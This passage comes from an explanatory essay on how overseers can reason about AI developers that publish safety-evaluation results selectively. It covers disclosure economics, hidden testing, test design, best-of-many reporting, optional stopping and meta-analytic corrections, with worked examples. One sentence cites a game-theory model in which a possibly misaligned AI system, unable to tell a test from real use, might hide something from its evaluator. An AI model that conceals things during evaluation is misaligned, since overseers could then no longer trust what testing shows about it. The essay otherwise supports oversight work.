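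Under the theory, developers also shouldn't be judged by how often they publish. Smith shows that when scores are normally distributed, the probability of disclosure doesn't depend on the average score. If readers know that a developer's models usually score well, they expect its unpublished scores to be higher too, so it can withhold results that a developer with a lower average would publish. Frequent publication is a sign of safety only if something else links the two, as in the earlier example, where careful developers both publish more and build safer models.

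Jung and Kwon describe how outsiders can sometimes learn later that a company hid a result. Suppose an outside tester reports that a model's safeguards fail 20% of the time, and the developer responds by publishing an internal test that shows 8%. The developer had no reason to publish 8% while readers assumed about 5%, but it has a good reason once they believe 20%. If the internal test is older than the outside report, the developer had been withholding it. When a developer publishes a result soon after bad publicity, an overseer should therefore ask when the test was run.

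### Trade secrets, hazardous detail and other costs

Verrecchia (1983), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, dropped the premise that publication is free. The overseer knows that the developer has a result, but publishing it costs the developer an amount c, which might represent the help it gives to competitors. To keep the arithmetic simple, c uses the same units as the score. The developer publishes only if doing so raises the overseer's estimate by more than c, so at the threshold:

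T − c = average of the scores below T

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the right-hand side is T/2, so T is 2c. When c is 0.1, developers withhold every score below 0.2, and the overseer should estimate 0.1 after silence. A developer with a score of 0.15 would raise that estimate by only 0.05 by publishing, which is less than c. If c is 0.5 or more, no developer publishes.

In this example, every developer has a genuine reason for secrecy, and publishing would harm a developer equally whether its score was good or bad. Silence still suggests a low score, because developers with high scores gain enough from publishing to accept that harm. An overseer who accepts that a trade secret is real should not conclude that the missing score is probably average, unless the harm is so great that developers with excellent scores would also have stayed silent.

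Smith mentions a common objection to this theory, that the cost of disclosure should depend on the news. For AI evaluations, it often would. Trade secrets may be most valuable when the result is good, since competitors want to copy a training method or safeguard that works. A developer might therefore withhold a strong result. Bad results more often involve hazardous detail, because testers have a working jailbreak to describe only if the safeguards failed. But the developer can usually publish the failure rate without that detail, so c is small for the rate alone.

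The overseer can use the inventory to choose between the two theories. Smith recommends Verrecchia's cost explanation where managers clearly have the information, as when companies redact contracts they have to file, and Dye's explanation where investors can't tell whether managers have it, as with drug companies whose clinical trials produce results at unknown times. Verrecchia's explanation therefore fits a result known to be withheld, and Dye's fits a row marked as unknown. Many unknown rows will need both, because the developer may have no result and, if it has one, would be harmed by publishing it.

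A developer may also be silent because it chose not to run an evaluation. *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022) studies a sender who first chooses whether to pay for evidence and then whether to pay again to disclose it. In one worked example, the true value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, κ scales the cost of learning about it, and γ is the cost of disclosure. The sender gathers evidence only if κ is at most 1 and γ is between κ/4 and 1/2 − κ/4. If κ is 0.4, for example, γ must be between 0.1 and 0.4.

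Developers have less reason to test when disclosing results is very burdensome, but also when it is very easy. A developer that would publish any result can't expect testing to improve a Bayesian reader's estimate of the model's safety, because the reader's possible estimates after publication must average to the estimate beforehand. The developer can expect to gain from testing only if it can withhold some results, which is the root of the argument over whether compulsory disclosure discourages testing. This calculation leaves out the developer's own need to know whether its product is dangerous, which is a strong reason to test whatever outsiders believe. Still, an overseer who confirms that a developer never ran a test shouldn't assume the omission was innocent if the developer had reason to fear the result.

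### How outside testers affect what developers publish

Kartik and colleagues study disclosure when a second party also holds evidence, such as an independent tester examining the developer's AI model. In their analysis, the tester's presence may or may not lead the developer to publish more, depending on whether publishing or concealing is more burdensome for the developer.

Suppose publication is costly, as in Verrecchia's theory. A developer whose score is at the threshold knows that silence will leave the overseer too pessimistic about its model. If an outside tester also provides evidence, the developer can expect that evidence to correct part of that pessimism, on average. Publishing is then less worthwhile, so the developer withholds more. The overseer gains the tester's evidence but loses some of the developer's, and Kartik and colleagues find cases in which the overseer is worse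 informed overall. This can happen even if the developer and the tester have opposite interests.

Concealment has costs too, such as fines or damage to a company's reputation if an auditor or whistleblower reveals the truth. Kartik and colleagues cite Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. When these costs are larger than the costs of publication, a developer at the threshold between publishing and hiding has a score worse than the overseer will assume if it stays silent. The developer expects an outside tester to correct that assumption, so hiding is less attractive and it publishes more. If neither publishing nor concealing costs anything, the outside tester has no effect on the developer's choice.

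These results assume that each source cares only about the overseer's belief and that the sources' findings are independent given the truth. Testers who share the developer's blind spots would do less to correct the overseer's belief. In practice, outside testing works best when companies risk a penalty for hiding results.

### When the number of tests is hidden

The theories so far concern a single result. A developer that runs many tests may have no way to prove that it has disclosed every result, even if it wants to.

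*Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) analyses senders who can show any part of their evidence. In its simplest example, a sender may reveal fewer pieces of evidence than they have. Half the senders have none. Among the others, large amounts of evidence are more common if the state is good. From a prior of 50%, one piece lowers the probability of the good state to 43%, while two raise it to 53% and three to 63%. A sender with one piece therefore does better by claiming to have none. The reader should allow for this by lowering the probability after silence from 50% to about 47%, even though this also lowers it for senders who truly have nothing.

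Hidden failures are a harder case because the evidence that outsiders don't see is bad. Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results*, considers a researcher who chooses privately how much research to do and can hide unfavourable findings. A reader who can work out how much research the researcher had reason to do can count every missing result as unfavourable. Suppose a developer publishes seven passes, and an overseer has good grounds to think it ran ten tests with the error rates of the running example. Seven independent passes alone would raise a 50% prior that the model is safe to 98.9%, but counting the three missing results as failures lowers the probability to about 8%. This is unraveling applied to the number of tests, and its accuracy depends on the overseer's estimate of that number.

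In *Strategic Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014) study someone who runs tests in secret, one after another, and shows only the favourable outcomes. The tester can still persuade a reader by showing enough of them, if the tests are accurate enough, because favourable outcomes take more effort to collect when the truth is unfavourable.

In the running example, suppose each test is fresh and independent and costs one unit, permission to release is worth ten units, and the developer knows whether its model is safe. The overseer requires six passes and doesn't ask about failures. A safe model passes 95% of the time, so its developer can expect to spend 6.3 units. A developer with an unsafe model, which passes half the time, would need 12 tests on average. That would cost more than the release is worth, so it doesn't try. The six passes are therefore convincing even though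 the overseer doesn't know how many tests the developer ran.

This protection fails when the stakes are high relative to the cost of a test. If the release is worth 1,000 units, the overseer would have to demand more than 500 passes before a developer with an unsafe model gave up. Felgenhauer and Schulte find that persuasion becomes impossible if the tester's stakes are too high and it can show only a limited number of outcomes. A system card has room for a few dozen results, and rerunning an automated test costs very little compared with the revenue from a major model. So the length of a developer's list of passes can't persuade a careful reader who doesn't know how many attempts were made. The overseer has to learn the number of attempts or rely on tests that the developer couldn't repeat.

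*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) compares hidden testing with testing that the reader can observe. This matters to regulators, who may be able to make developers register each test.

### When the developer chooses the test

Publishing every result doesn't solve the problem if the developer designed the test to suit itself. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who chooses how to investigate a defendant but must report all the findings to a judge. The same example applies to an AI developer that designs a safety test and reports the full results to an overseer.

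The overseer gives the model a 30% probability of being safe and approves it if that probability reaches 50%. With no test, the overseer never approves. With a perfect test, the overseer approves 30% of the time, whenever the model is safe. But the developer can do better with a flawed test that safe models always pass and unsafe models pass three times in seven. The chance of a pass is:

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6

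Half of the models that pass are safe, so a pass raises the probability of safety to exactly 50% and the overseer approves. The developer gets approval 60% of the time, even though it hides nothing and the overseer knows exactly how the test works. A failure proves the model is unsafe, but the test is lenient enough that failures are not very common.

No test could do better for the developer against a reader who uses Bayes' rule. The highest possible chance of approval is the prior divided by the standard that the overseer sets, which gives the overseer some power:

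| Probability of safety needed for approval | Highest chance of approval | Share of unsafe models approved |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 43% |
| 75% | 40% | 14% |
| 90% | 33% | 5% |

A stricter standard forces the developer to choose a more informative test, but only if the overseer sticks to it. If wrongly approving a model is as bad as wrongly refusing one, an overseer who has announced that a model must be 90% likely to be safe will be tempted to approve one that is 60% likely to be safe. A developer who expects this will design a less informative test.

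Developers cannot tune an evaluation this exactly, but they can choose the question format, the pass mark and how hard testers try to draw out a dangerous ability. All of these affect how often an unsafe model passes. The 60% figure also assumes that the overseer knows how often that happens. Reed and colleagues found that even detailed model reports left out much of what a reader would need to estimate this rate. An overseer who thinks the test is stricter than it is would approve too often.

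### How far economists' results apply to AI developers

Economists devised these theories to describe sellers, company managers and people who present evidence to a decision maker. None of the economic papers above studies AI developers, so their thresholds and percentages may not apply here.

Researchers have applied game theory to AI safety, but mostly to decisions other than which evaluation results to publish. Kovařík and colleagues model a game between an evaluator, who decides whether to deploy an AI system, and the system itself, which may be misaligned and can't tell a good test from real use. In this game, the AI system might hide something, but the evaluator has no reason to deceive anyone. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) comes closer to the developer's position. It uses the economics of when to disclose software flaws to analyze how a developer should release a model that could help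 both attackers and defenders. It covers access to the model, not the publication of test results.

In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) turned records of historical London trials into games in which a prosecutor tries to persuade a court. They tested whether language models playing the court could imitate people who depart from Bayes' rule in specified ways. Large models could do so from instructions, but small ones mostly could not. They also cite work by de Clippel and Zhang showing that a reader's systematic mistakes can change which test a persuader should design. A developer facing overconfident readers might therefore choose a different evaluation from the one in the table's calculations.

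AI companies' private testing of model variants on Chatbot Arena is almost the same as the hidden testing that economists describe, and nothing else these companies do fits the theory as closely.

The theories don't fully explain how ordinary companies behave either. Smith notes that managers often release bad news, and that Bertomeu and colleagues could not account for how often this happens when they fitted disclosure theories to earnings forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for candour or fear lawsuits if they keep quiet. AI developers publish unfavourable results too, such as xAI's figure for how often Grok 4 lied under pressure. The simple theories predict that xAI would have withheld a result like that unless silence would have looked even worse. An overseer can trust the direction of the main results, such as silence becoming worse news as p rises, more than the exact thresholds.

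### Whether readers are sceptical enough

Unraveling also depends on readers, because a developer publishes a mediocre score only if readers would assume something worse from silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory. A sender learned a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or withhold it, but could not misstate it. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses and senders earned more for high ones, so the theory predicts that receivers will treat silence as a 1.

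Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about withheld numbers unless they received repeated feedback. Jin and colleagues also asked participants what they expected others to do. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average and closely related to how much senders withheld. The senders seem to have hidden bad numbers because they correctly expected receivers to be lenient.

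The five-score example shows why this leniency persists. If overseers estimate an unpublished score at 2.5, a developer with a 1 or a 2 does better by staying silent, while one with a 3 or higher publishes. The unpublished scores actually average 1.5, so overseers overestimate them by a full point. They would notice the error only if those scores later came out.

Receivers in this laboratory game had a simpler task than judging a system card, because they knew that the sender had a number. Professional regulators may be more suspicious than the participants were, but they get little of the feedback that helped the participants, because withheld evaluation results seldom become public. Regulators might also be too suspicious and treat a test that was never run as a concealed failure, a mistake that was impossible in the experiment.

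An article for VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers understand what silence means. One way might be to show readers several disclosure choices together. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* builds on the experiment by Jin and colleagues to test this. The theory is that readers who see which attributes a sender reveals and which it hides will think about why. Having more attributes to disclose might also lead senders to reveal more, if they expect readers to work out what the gaps mean. A test inventory similarly puts the blanks next to the published scores, so the reader can see, for example, that a developer reported its scores for biology and persuasion but not the hacking score it had promised.

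## Building the disclosure rule into the update

Bayes' rule can handle selective publication if the overseer counts the developer's choice of what to publish as part of the observation. After reading a system card that reports four passed evaluations, the overseer should estimate how likely this developer was to obtain those results and publish only them if the model is safe, and how likely if it is unsafe.

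Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, use an old puzzle to show why the disclosure rule matters. Two of three prisoners, A, B and C, will be executed. A asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will die, and the jailer names B. If A considers only the fact that B will die, A's chance of execution seems to fall from 2/3 to 1/2. But the jailer would never have named A, and could choose whom to name only if both B and C were going to die. If the jailer chooses at random in that case, A's chance is still 2/3. If the jailer names C whenever possible, hearing "B" means that C will live, so A is certain to die. A can safely ignore how the jailer chose only if the jailer was equally likely to name B in every situation where B dies. Grünwald and Halpern find that this condition rarely holds.

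### The selection-adjusted likelihood

For one published result, Rasines and Young (2020), in *Bayesian Selective Inference*, give the general correction:

adjusted likelihood = f(y | θ) × p(y) / φ(θ)

Here θ is the unknown fact about the model, such as whether it is safe or how often it does harm, and y is the result. The first factor, f(y | θ), is the probability of that result given θ (or the probability density, if the score is continuous). The second, p(y), is the chance that the developer publishes it. The denominator, φ(θ), is the overall chance that a test of a model with that θ leads to a publication, which equals p(y) averaged over all the results the model might produce.

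As before, the chance of publishing a given result, p(y), cancels out of the likelihood ratio, but the denominator, φ, doesn't. Suppose the developer in the running example publishes every pass and no failures. Then φ is 0.95 for a safe model and 0.50 for an unsafe one. The likelihood ratio for a published pass is (0.95 / 0.95) / (0.50 / 0.50) = 1, so the pass gives no evidence about whether the model is safe. Without the denominator, the ratio would be 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9.

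The update should include the denominator if the developer would have rerun the test on the same model until it passed, because the overseer would then have seen a pass whatever the model was like. If the developer ran only one test, ran it once, and the overseer knew about it, the denominator should be left out, because the overseer would have noticed the missing result if the model had failed.

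The correct update also depends on the prior. An overseer might start from the share of safe models among those whose developers published a pass, which is 65.5% in the example. That share already reflects selection, so the overseer should divide by φ, which leaves the estimate at 65.5%. Multiplying the odds by 1.9 again would count the same pass twice and give 78.3%.

*The Search for Truth through Data* (2019) notes that publishing every pass and no failures is an extreme case of a more general rule, in which each outcome has its own chance of publication. The next table is for a developer that publishes every pass but only some failures, and retests one model until it publishes a result.

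| Share of failures published | Safe after a published pass | Safe after a published failure |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 65.5% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 59.4% | 7.1% |
| 20% | 54.3% | 5.9% |
| 0% | 50.0% | no failure appears |

When developers suppress failures, a published pass is weaker evidence of safety, and a published failure is slightly stronger evidence of danger because it suggests that other failures went unpublished.

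Whether a Bayesian needs to correct for selection depends on how the selection happens, as Yekutieli (2008) shows in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*. Some Bayesians have denied that any correction is necessary. The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 1994 that a posterior already takes all the data into account, so it doesn't matter why someone chose to look at a particular result. Suppose students' abilities follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each exam score is a student's ability plus noise with variance 1. If each student takes the exam once and a college admits everyone who scores above 0, the best estimate of an admitted student's ability given a score of 1 is 0.5, with no correction. But if each student retakes the exam, with fresh noise each time, until the score is above 0, the best estimate for a score of 1 is only 0.10.

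Rasines and Young suggest always dividing by φ, because it is often unclear which of these situations applies. This protects against bias but can discard good evidence. For a developer that ran only one test, once, it would reduce the ratio from 1.9 to 1. An overseer who can't tell what the developer did should instead give each possibility a probability, as in the mixture calculation below.

### Four published passes

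A system card usually contains several results, so the overseer needs the probability of the whole card. In the running example, the card shows four passes and no failures. The table gives the probability of this card under five disclosure rules, assuming independent tests and a 50% prior.

| What the developer does | Chance of this card if safe | Chance if unsafe | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
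| Runs four tests, publishes everything | 81.5% | 6.3% | 92.9% |
| Runs five, publishes four passes if it has at least four | 97.7% | 18.8% | 83.9% |
| Runs ten, publishes four passes if it has at least four | over 99.9% | 82.8% | 54.7% |
| Runs twenty, publishes four passes if it has at least four | over 99.9% | 99.9% | 50.0% |
| Runs ten, publishes every pass | 0.0003% | 20.5% | 0.001% |

With five tests, an unsafe model passes at least four in 6 of the 32 equally likely sequences of results, or 18.8% of the time. A safe model does so 97.7% of the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5.2, compared with 13.0 when the developer ran only four tests. With twenty tests, both safe and unsafe models would almost certainly pass at least four, so the card provides almost no evidence of safety.

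Two of the rules involve ten tests but lead to opposite conclusions. If the developer publishes only four passes however many it has, the six unpublished results could be passes or failures. If it publishes every pass, all six must be failures, and the claim that the model is safe is nearly refuted. Knowing how many tests the developer ran is therefore not enough to interpret the card.

A developer with ten passes would look much better if it published all ten, so the rule of showing exactly four needs an explanation. Space might be limited, or it might be customary to report the same four benchmarks for every model. The second explanation is less worrying, because a developer that fixed the benchmarks in advance did not choose them by result.

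Knowing the number of tests still helps, and a developer could disclose it without releasing any findings. For example, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* considers an exit clause that would let a developer block a review's findings but still require it to disclose the review's purpose and dates. Readers could then count the blocked reviews.

Often the overseer knows which tests the developer might have run, but not which it did run. *Disclosure Risk and Price Drift* (Shin, 2006) analyses the same problem in company disclosures. A firm has several projects, and its manager learns each project's outcome with some fixed probability. The manager then discloses every success and no failures, which Shin calls the "sanitization strategy". As in Dye's theory, investors treat silence about a project as bad news, but not as proof of failure.

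Suppose an AI developer's test inventory lists ten tests, each with an even chance of being run, and the developer publishes every pass and withholds every failure. Four rows show passes and six are blank. The chance of a blank is 1 − 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.525 for a safe model and 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 for an unsafe one, so each blank multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.7. Six blanks reduce those odds from 13.0 to 1.53, a probability of 60.5%. If each test instead had a 90% chance of being run, the same four passes and six blanks would leave only a 0.4% probability that the model is safe.

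Shin also shows that when investors are unsure how much a manager knows, good news makes them think the manager knows more. Similarly, each published pass suggests that the developer ran more of the inventory, so the blanks are more likely to be failures.

### When the disclosure rule is uncertain

An overseer who can't decide between disclosure rules can average over them. Suppose the overseer thinks it equally likely that the developer ran four tests and reported them all, or ran ten and picked four passes. The probability of the card is then:

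if safe: 0.5 × 0.815 + 0.5 × 1.000 = 0.907

if unsafe: 0.5 × 0.0625 + 0.5 × 0.828 = 0.445

The likelihood ratio is 2.04, so the probability that the model is safe rises from 50% to 67.1%. This is lower than 73.8%, the simple average of the probabilities under the two disclosure rules, because the card is also evidence about which rule the developer follows. A developer that picks its results would produce four clean passes 91.4% of the time, whereas one that reports everything would do so 43.9% of the time. The card therefore raises the overseer's probability that the developer picks its results from 50% to 67.6%. Weighting the two probabilities of safety by the revised probabilities of the rules gives 67.1% again.

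This calculation assumes that the disclosure rule is unrelated to the model's safety. If the overseer instead thinks that developers choose which results to publish for 30% of safe models and 70% of unsafe ones, the probability that the model is safe, given the same card, is only 59.3%.

Anyone who disputes the answer can point to the belief they would change. For example, a developer might argue that the overseer was wrong to assign a 50% probability to the developer picking which results to publish, and support this by showing how many tests it ran. The answer still depends on which disclosure rules the overseer included, and the card can't provide evidence for a rule the overseer left out.

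### Publishing the best of many runs

Selection can also distort a measured rate. Suppose a model's true harm rate is 5%. Its developer tests it on ten random samples of 100 prompts each and publishes only the sample with the fewest harmful outputs. On average, that sample has about two harmful outputs, so the published harm rate is about 2%.

For a count like this, the expected value is the probability that it is at least 1, plus the probability that it is at least 2, and so on. The lowest of ten counts is at least a given value only if all ten are, so its expected value uses each single-sample probability raised to the tenth power.

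| Harmful outputs | Chance that one sample has at least this many | Chance that all ten do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | 94.2% |
| 2 | 96.3% | 68.5% |
| 3 | 88.2% | 28.4% |
| 4 | 74.2% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 56.4% | 0.3% |

The last column adds up to 1.97. With two samples instead of ten, the expected best score is 3.8%, and with fifty it is 0.9%. Larger samples reduce the effect because their scores vary less by chance, so the best of ten samples of 10,000 prompts would average about 4.7%.

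If the overseer knows that the published score is the best of ten, correcting for that selection can reverse which harm rate the score supports. Suppose the published score is 2 harmful outputs in 100, and the model's true harm rate is either 2% or 5%. If the developer drew one sample of 100 outputs, the score favours 2% by 3.4 to 1. If it drew ten samples and published the best, the score favours 5% by 70 to 1, because a model with a 2% harm rate would almost always have at least one sample with fewer than two harmful outputs.

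A selected score can be more informative than a random one if the reader knows how the sender selected it. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a reader who sees the highest of several measurements with one who sees a single random measurement. If the measurement errors are normally distributed, the highest values cluster more tightly than random ones, so the reader learns more from selected data. If the errors follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the reader learns less.

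In the harm-rate example, selection helps. An overseer who must guess between 2% and 5%, and thinks them equally likely, will be right 80% of the time after seeing one random sample and 85% after seeing one they know is the best of ten. Seeing all ten would raise this to more than 99%, so full disclosure is still better. Readers may also fail to correct for selection. *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment based on an earlier version of this theory, found that people playing the researcher behaved as predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed significantly from the predictions. The researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

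The overseer usually can't detect this kind of selection from the published scores alone. *When is p-hacking detectable?* (Faridani, 2025) gives an example from research statistics. Suppose true effects follow a standard normal distribution, and each researcher measures an effect twice, with standard normal errors, and reports the larger result. Each reported result is then the sum of a standard normal variable and the larger of two others. Honest single measurements would have the same distribution if the true effects were distributed like the larger of two standard normal variables, so no test of the reported results can tell the two cases apart, even with unlimited data. The overseer needs another source to learn how many runs took place.

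### Choosing among different variants

A developer that tests ten different variants may find a safer model, whereas rerunning one model ten times can't make it safer. This distinction also arose in the dispute over private variants on Chatbot Arena.

Suppose the true harm rates of a developer's variants follow a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The winning variant produced 2 harmful outputs in 100, so the beta formula from earlier gives it an expected harm rate of (5 + 2) / (100 + 100), or 3.5%. If all ten scores had instead come from one model with a known harm rate of 5%, the winning score would be due to luck rather than a real difference, and the estimate would stay at 5%.

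The estimate would still be 3.5% if the overseer had tested only this variant. Senn (2008) examines this apparent paradox, which Dawid had pointed out, in an example that Yekutieli summarises. A company tests several drug compounds and estimates the effect of the one with the best result. If the true effects come from a known distribution, that estimate doesn't depend on how many other compounds were tested, because the prior already pulls every extreme result towards the average and so allows for the luck in the best one.

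A winning variant's score is misleading without a realistic prior. Yekutieli simulated 100,000 measurements and selected the 932 that stood out most. When the prior was the distribution that had generated the true values, 95% intervals contained the truth for 95.3% of the selected cases. With a uniform prior, the intervals contained the truth for only 65.4% of those cases, although they achieved their stated coverage across all 100,000. An overseer who takes a winning variant's score at face value also makes the mistake of assuming a uniform prior.

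*Supplement to the paper Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017) describes two extreme cases. Selective publication doesn't alter the posterior if every study measures a different, unrelated quantity, but the posterior has to include the denominator φ if they all measure the same one. Variants of one AI model usually fall between these cases, because they share most of their training and probably many of their weaknesses.

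In that middle case, the rejected variants' scores are useful evidence. When Senn assumes that the compounds belong to a class with an unknown average effect, the estimate for the winner depends on the number of other compounds and their average result. A developer that publishes only the winner's score withholds this information. If the other nine variants averaged 12% harm, a winning score of 2% would look much luckier than if they had averaged 3%. The overseer should therefore ask for the average score and the number of variants, or for a new test of the winner on prompts that weren't used to choose it.

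### Stopping when the results look good

A developer can also run tests one at a time and stop when it likes the results so far. Statisticians call this optional stopping. It invalidates ordinary significance tests, because a researcher who keeps checking the data will eventually get a significant result by chance. Many Bayesians say their methods don't have this problem.

In the running example, a developer publishes, in order, a pass, a failure and three more passes, then stops. This sequence has a probability of 0.95⁴ × 0.05 = 4.1% for a safe model and 0.5⁵ = 3.1% for an unsafe one, so the likelihood ratio is 1.30 and the posterior probability of safety is 56.6%. The posterior is the same whether the developer had planned five tests or had decided to stop at the fourth pass, because both plans produce this sequence with the same probabilities.

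A developer with an unsafe model also has little chance of misleading the reader by stopping early if it publishes every result. However long the developer keeps testing, the likelihood ratio in favour of safety has at most a 1 in 13 chance of ever reaching 13, the value for four straight passes. In general, the chance that the ratio in favour of a false claim ever reaches k is at most 1/k.

That limit disappears if the developer leaves out the failure. Any model that sometimes passes will eventually pass four times, so a card with four passes has probability 1 for safe and unsafe models alike, and the overseer should stay at 50%. The immunity also fails if the developer bases the decision to stop on information the reader can't see, such as a private trial in which the next test went badly.

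Even with full reporting, the claim that Bayesian updating is immune to optional stopping needs qualification. *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2018) notes that different authors mean quite different things by this claim, and that it often holds only informally or in restricted settings. De Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, trace much of the trouble to default priors, which analysts use for convenience and not because they believe them. The problems are severe with some default priors and absent with others.

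The Jeffreys prior depends on the plan for collecting data. Suppose a developer reports 3 harmful outputs in 300 trials. If it had planned to run 300 trials, the Jeffreys prior gives a posterior mean harm rate of 1.16%. If it had planned to stop at the third harmful output, the same data give 1.00%. An overseer who bases the prior on knowledge of the model, not on the testing plan, gets the same answer in both cases. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) accepts that Bayesian inference's immunity to stopping rules needs qualifying, and cites the principle that data should include information on how the values arose. By that standard, a system card should state when and why the developer stopped testing.

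### Learning from a developer's record

A developer's disclosure rule is easier to infer from several releases than from one. The next table continues the mixture example. The overseer starts out thinking it equally likely that the developer runs four tests and reports them all, or runs ten and reports only four passes. The overseer also assumes that the developer follows the same rule for every release. Each new model has a 50% prior probability of being safe, independently of the others, and each card shows four passes.

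| Cards so far, all with four passes | Belief that the developer picks its results | Probability that each model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.6% | 67.1% |
| 2 | 81.3% | 61.8% |
| 3 | 90.1% | 58.5% |
| 4 | 95.0% | 56.6% |

Each perfect card roughly doubles the odds that the developer chooses which results to publish. The last column applies to every model in the series, because a later card changes how the overseer should read the earlier ones. The first model's probability of safety falls from 67.1% to 56.6%, even though no one has tested it again.

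A developer could fairly object that a maker of safe models would also have a perfect record. The prior for each model should reflect that possibility. If the overseer thought each model was 90% likely to be safe, four perfect cards would raise the belief that the developer is picking results to only 76%. A safe model passes all four tests 81.5% of the time, so a few perfect cards from a careful developer aren't very suspicious.

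One published failure can make a developer's earlier results more credible. Suppose the fifth card shows three passes and a failure. In the 50% example, a developer that picks four passes would never publish such a card, so the overseer learns that this developer reports everything. The new model is only 40.7% likely to be safe, but the probability for each of the four earlier models rises from 56.6% to 92.9%.

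The jump is this large only because the overseer considered just two rules. A developer might publish a minor failure to make its other results more believable, so the overseer should also assign some probability to that rule. A published failure is better evidence of honest reporting if publishing it hurt the developer, for example because it concerned a danger that customers or regulators care about.

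Developers also change their disclosure habits, especially after a change of managers, a new law or a public embarrassment. An overseer can allow for this by moving their belief about the disclosure rule part of the way back to its starting value before each release. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the developer has chosen a new rule, and the new rule is equally likely to allow picking or not. A 95% belief that the developer picks which results to publish then falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50%, or 86%.

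It helps to record each report when it appears, not only the latest one. Long's *Bayesian Frontier-Evaluation Testing Under Repeated Top-k Reporting* studies public evidence that shows only the best few scores at a time. Repeated snapshots can reveal the path of progress, whereas a final list may fit several paths with different timing. In simulations, the method using repeated snapshots answered a yes-or-no question about progress correctly in 219 of 225 cases. A method using only final lists did equally well on that question in a matched comparison, so the advantage of snapshots was in reconstructing the path. For an overseer, the path includes when a developer stopped reporting a test, which can help show whether the omission followed a bad result.

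## Estimating selection from many published reports

The calculations in the last section started from a guess about the disclosure rule, such as an even chance that the developer chooses which results to publish. An overseer with many published reports could try to estimate the rule instead. Statisticians have worked on this problem for decades in meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies of the same question. The problem arises there because striking findings reach journals more often than dull ones. Their methods all compare the published results with the pattern the analyst would expect without selection. That pattern is assumed, and the estimate of selection is only as reliable as the assumption.

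### Gaps in a funnel plot

A funnel plot has one dot for each study, with the estimated effect on one axis and its standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) on the other. Small studies have large standard errors, so their estimates scatter more widely than those of large studies. If researchers published everything, the dots would form a roughly symmetrical funnel around the true effect. If they don't publish small studies with disappointing results, one corner of the funnel is empty.

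Trim-and-fill, a method by Duval and Tweedie, uses that symmetry to correct the average. The analyst removes the most extreme small studies from the fuller side until the rest look symmetrical, and finds the centre of what remains. The analyst then restores the removed studies and adds an invented mirror image of each to stand for a missing study. *Preclinical effects of naringin on bone outcomes in animal models of osteoporosis* applies the method to studies of a compound from citrus fruit. For bone mineral density, trim-and-fill added 4 invented studies to 22 real ones and lowered the estimated effect from 2.30 to 2.10. For one measure of bone thickness, it added 7 to 17 and lowered the estimate from 2.35 to 1.36. The paper treats these estimates as checks on how fragile the result is, not as corrected effects, which seems right because nobody knows whether the missing studies exist.

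The method needs perhaps ten or more studies of different sizes, and it goes wrong when small studies differ from large ones for reasons other than selective publication, as they often would in AI testing. For example, testers may run their hardest agentic tasks only a few times because each run is expensive. If the tasks measure dangerous ability, these small evaluations will tend to show less ability and make the model look safer. The funnel would then be lopsided in the same way as if the developer had hidden failures, even if it had published every result.

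### Weight functions

A weight function gives the relative chance that each possible result gets published. *Modeling Publication Selection Effects in Meta-Analysis* (Hedges, 1992) uses a step function, which assigns the same weight to all results within a given range of p-values. The analyst uses the selection-adjusted likelihood from the last section, but now estimates the weights and the true effect together from all the published results.

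Suppose developers have published 100 results from comparable safety tests. Each result is a safety margin, the number of standard errors by which the measured harm rate fell below the permitted limit. A positive margin is a pass.

| Published margin | Number of results |
|---|---|
| Below 0 (a failure) | 10 |
| 0 to 1 | 50 |
| Above 1 | 40 |

The analyst assumes that every model has the same true margin, that measurement errors are normally distributed, and that developers are as likely to publish a narrow pass as a comfortable one. The share of published passes with margins above 1 then depends only on the true margin. A true margin of 0.5 would put that share at 44.6%, which matches the 40 out of 90 in the table. With that margin, 30.9% of tests fail, so 90 passes should come with about 40 failures. Developers published only 10, so they are about a quarter as likely to publish a failure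 as a pass. The published margins would average 0.84, compared with the true margin of 0.5.

The estimated weight is only relative. If developers published half of their passes and an eighth of their failures, they would have run 260 tests instead of 130, but the table would look the same and the estimate of 0.5 would still be correct.

Pass and fail labels alone would not have been enough to estimate selection. Ninety passes and ten failures could come from models that pass 90% of the time and developers who publish everything, or from models that pass half the time and developers who publish every pass but only one failure in nine. The analyst could tell these cases apart only by looking at how far the passes cleared the limit.

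Even with the margins, 100 results leave the weight for failures uncertain. Chance variation in the split among the passes is enough to put it anywhere from about 13% to 45%. With 30 results in the same proportions, the range is 7% to 74%.

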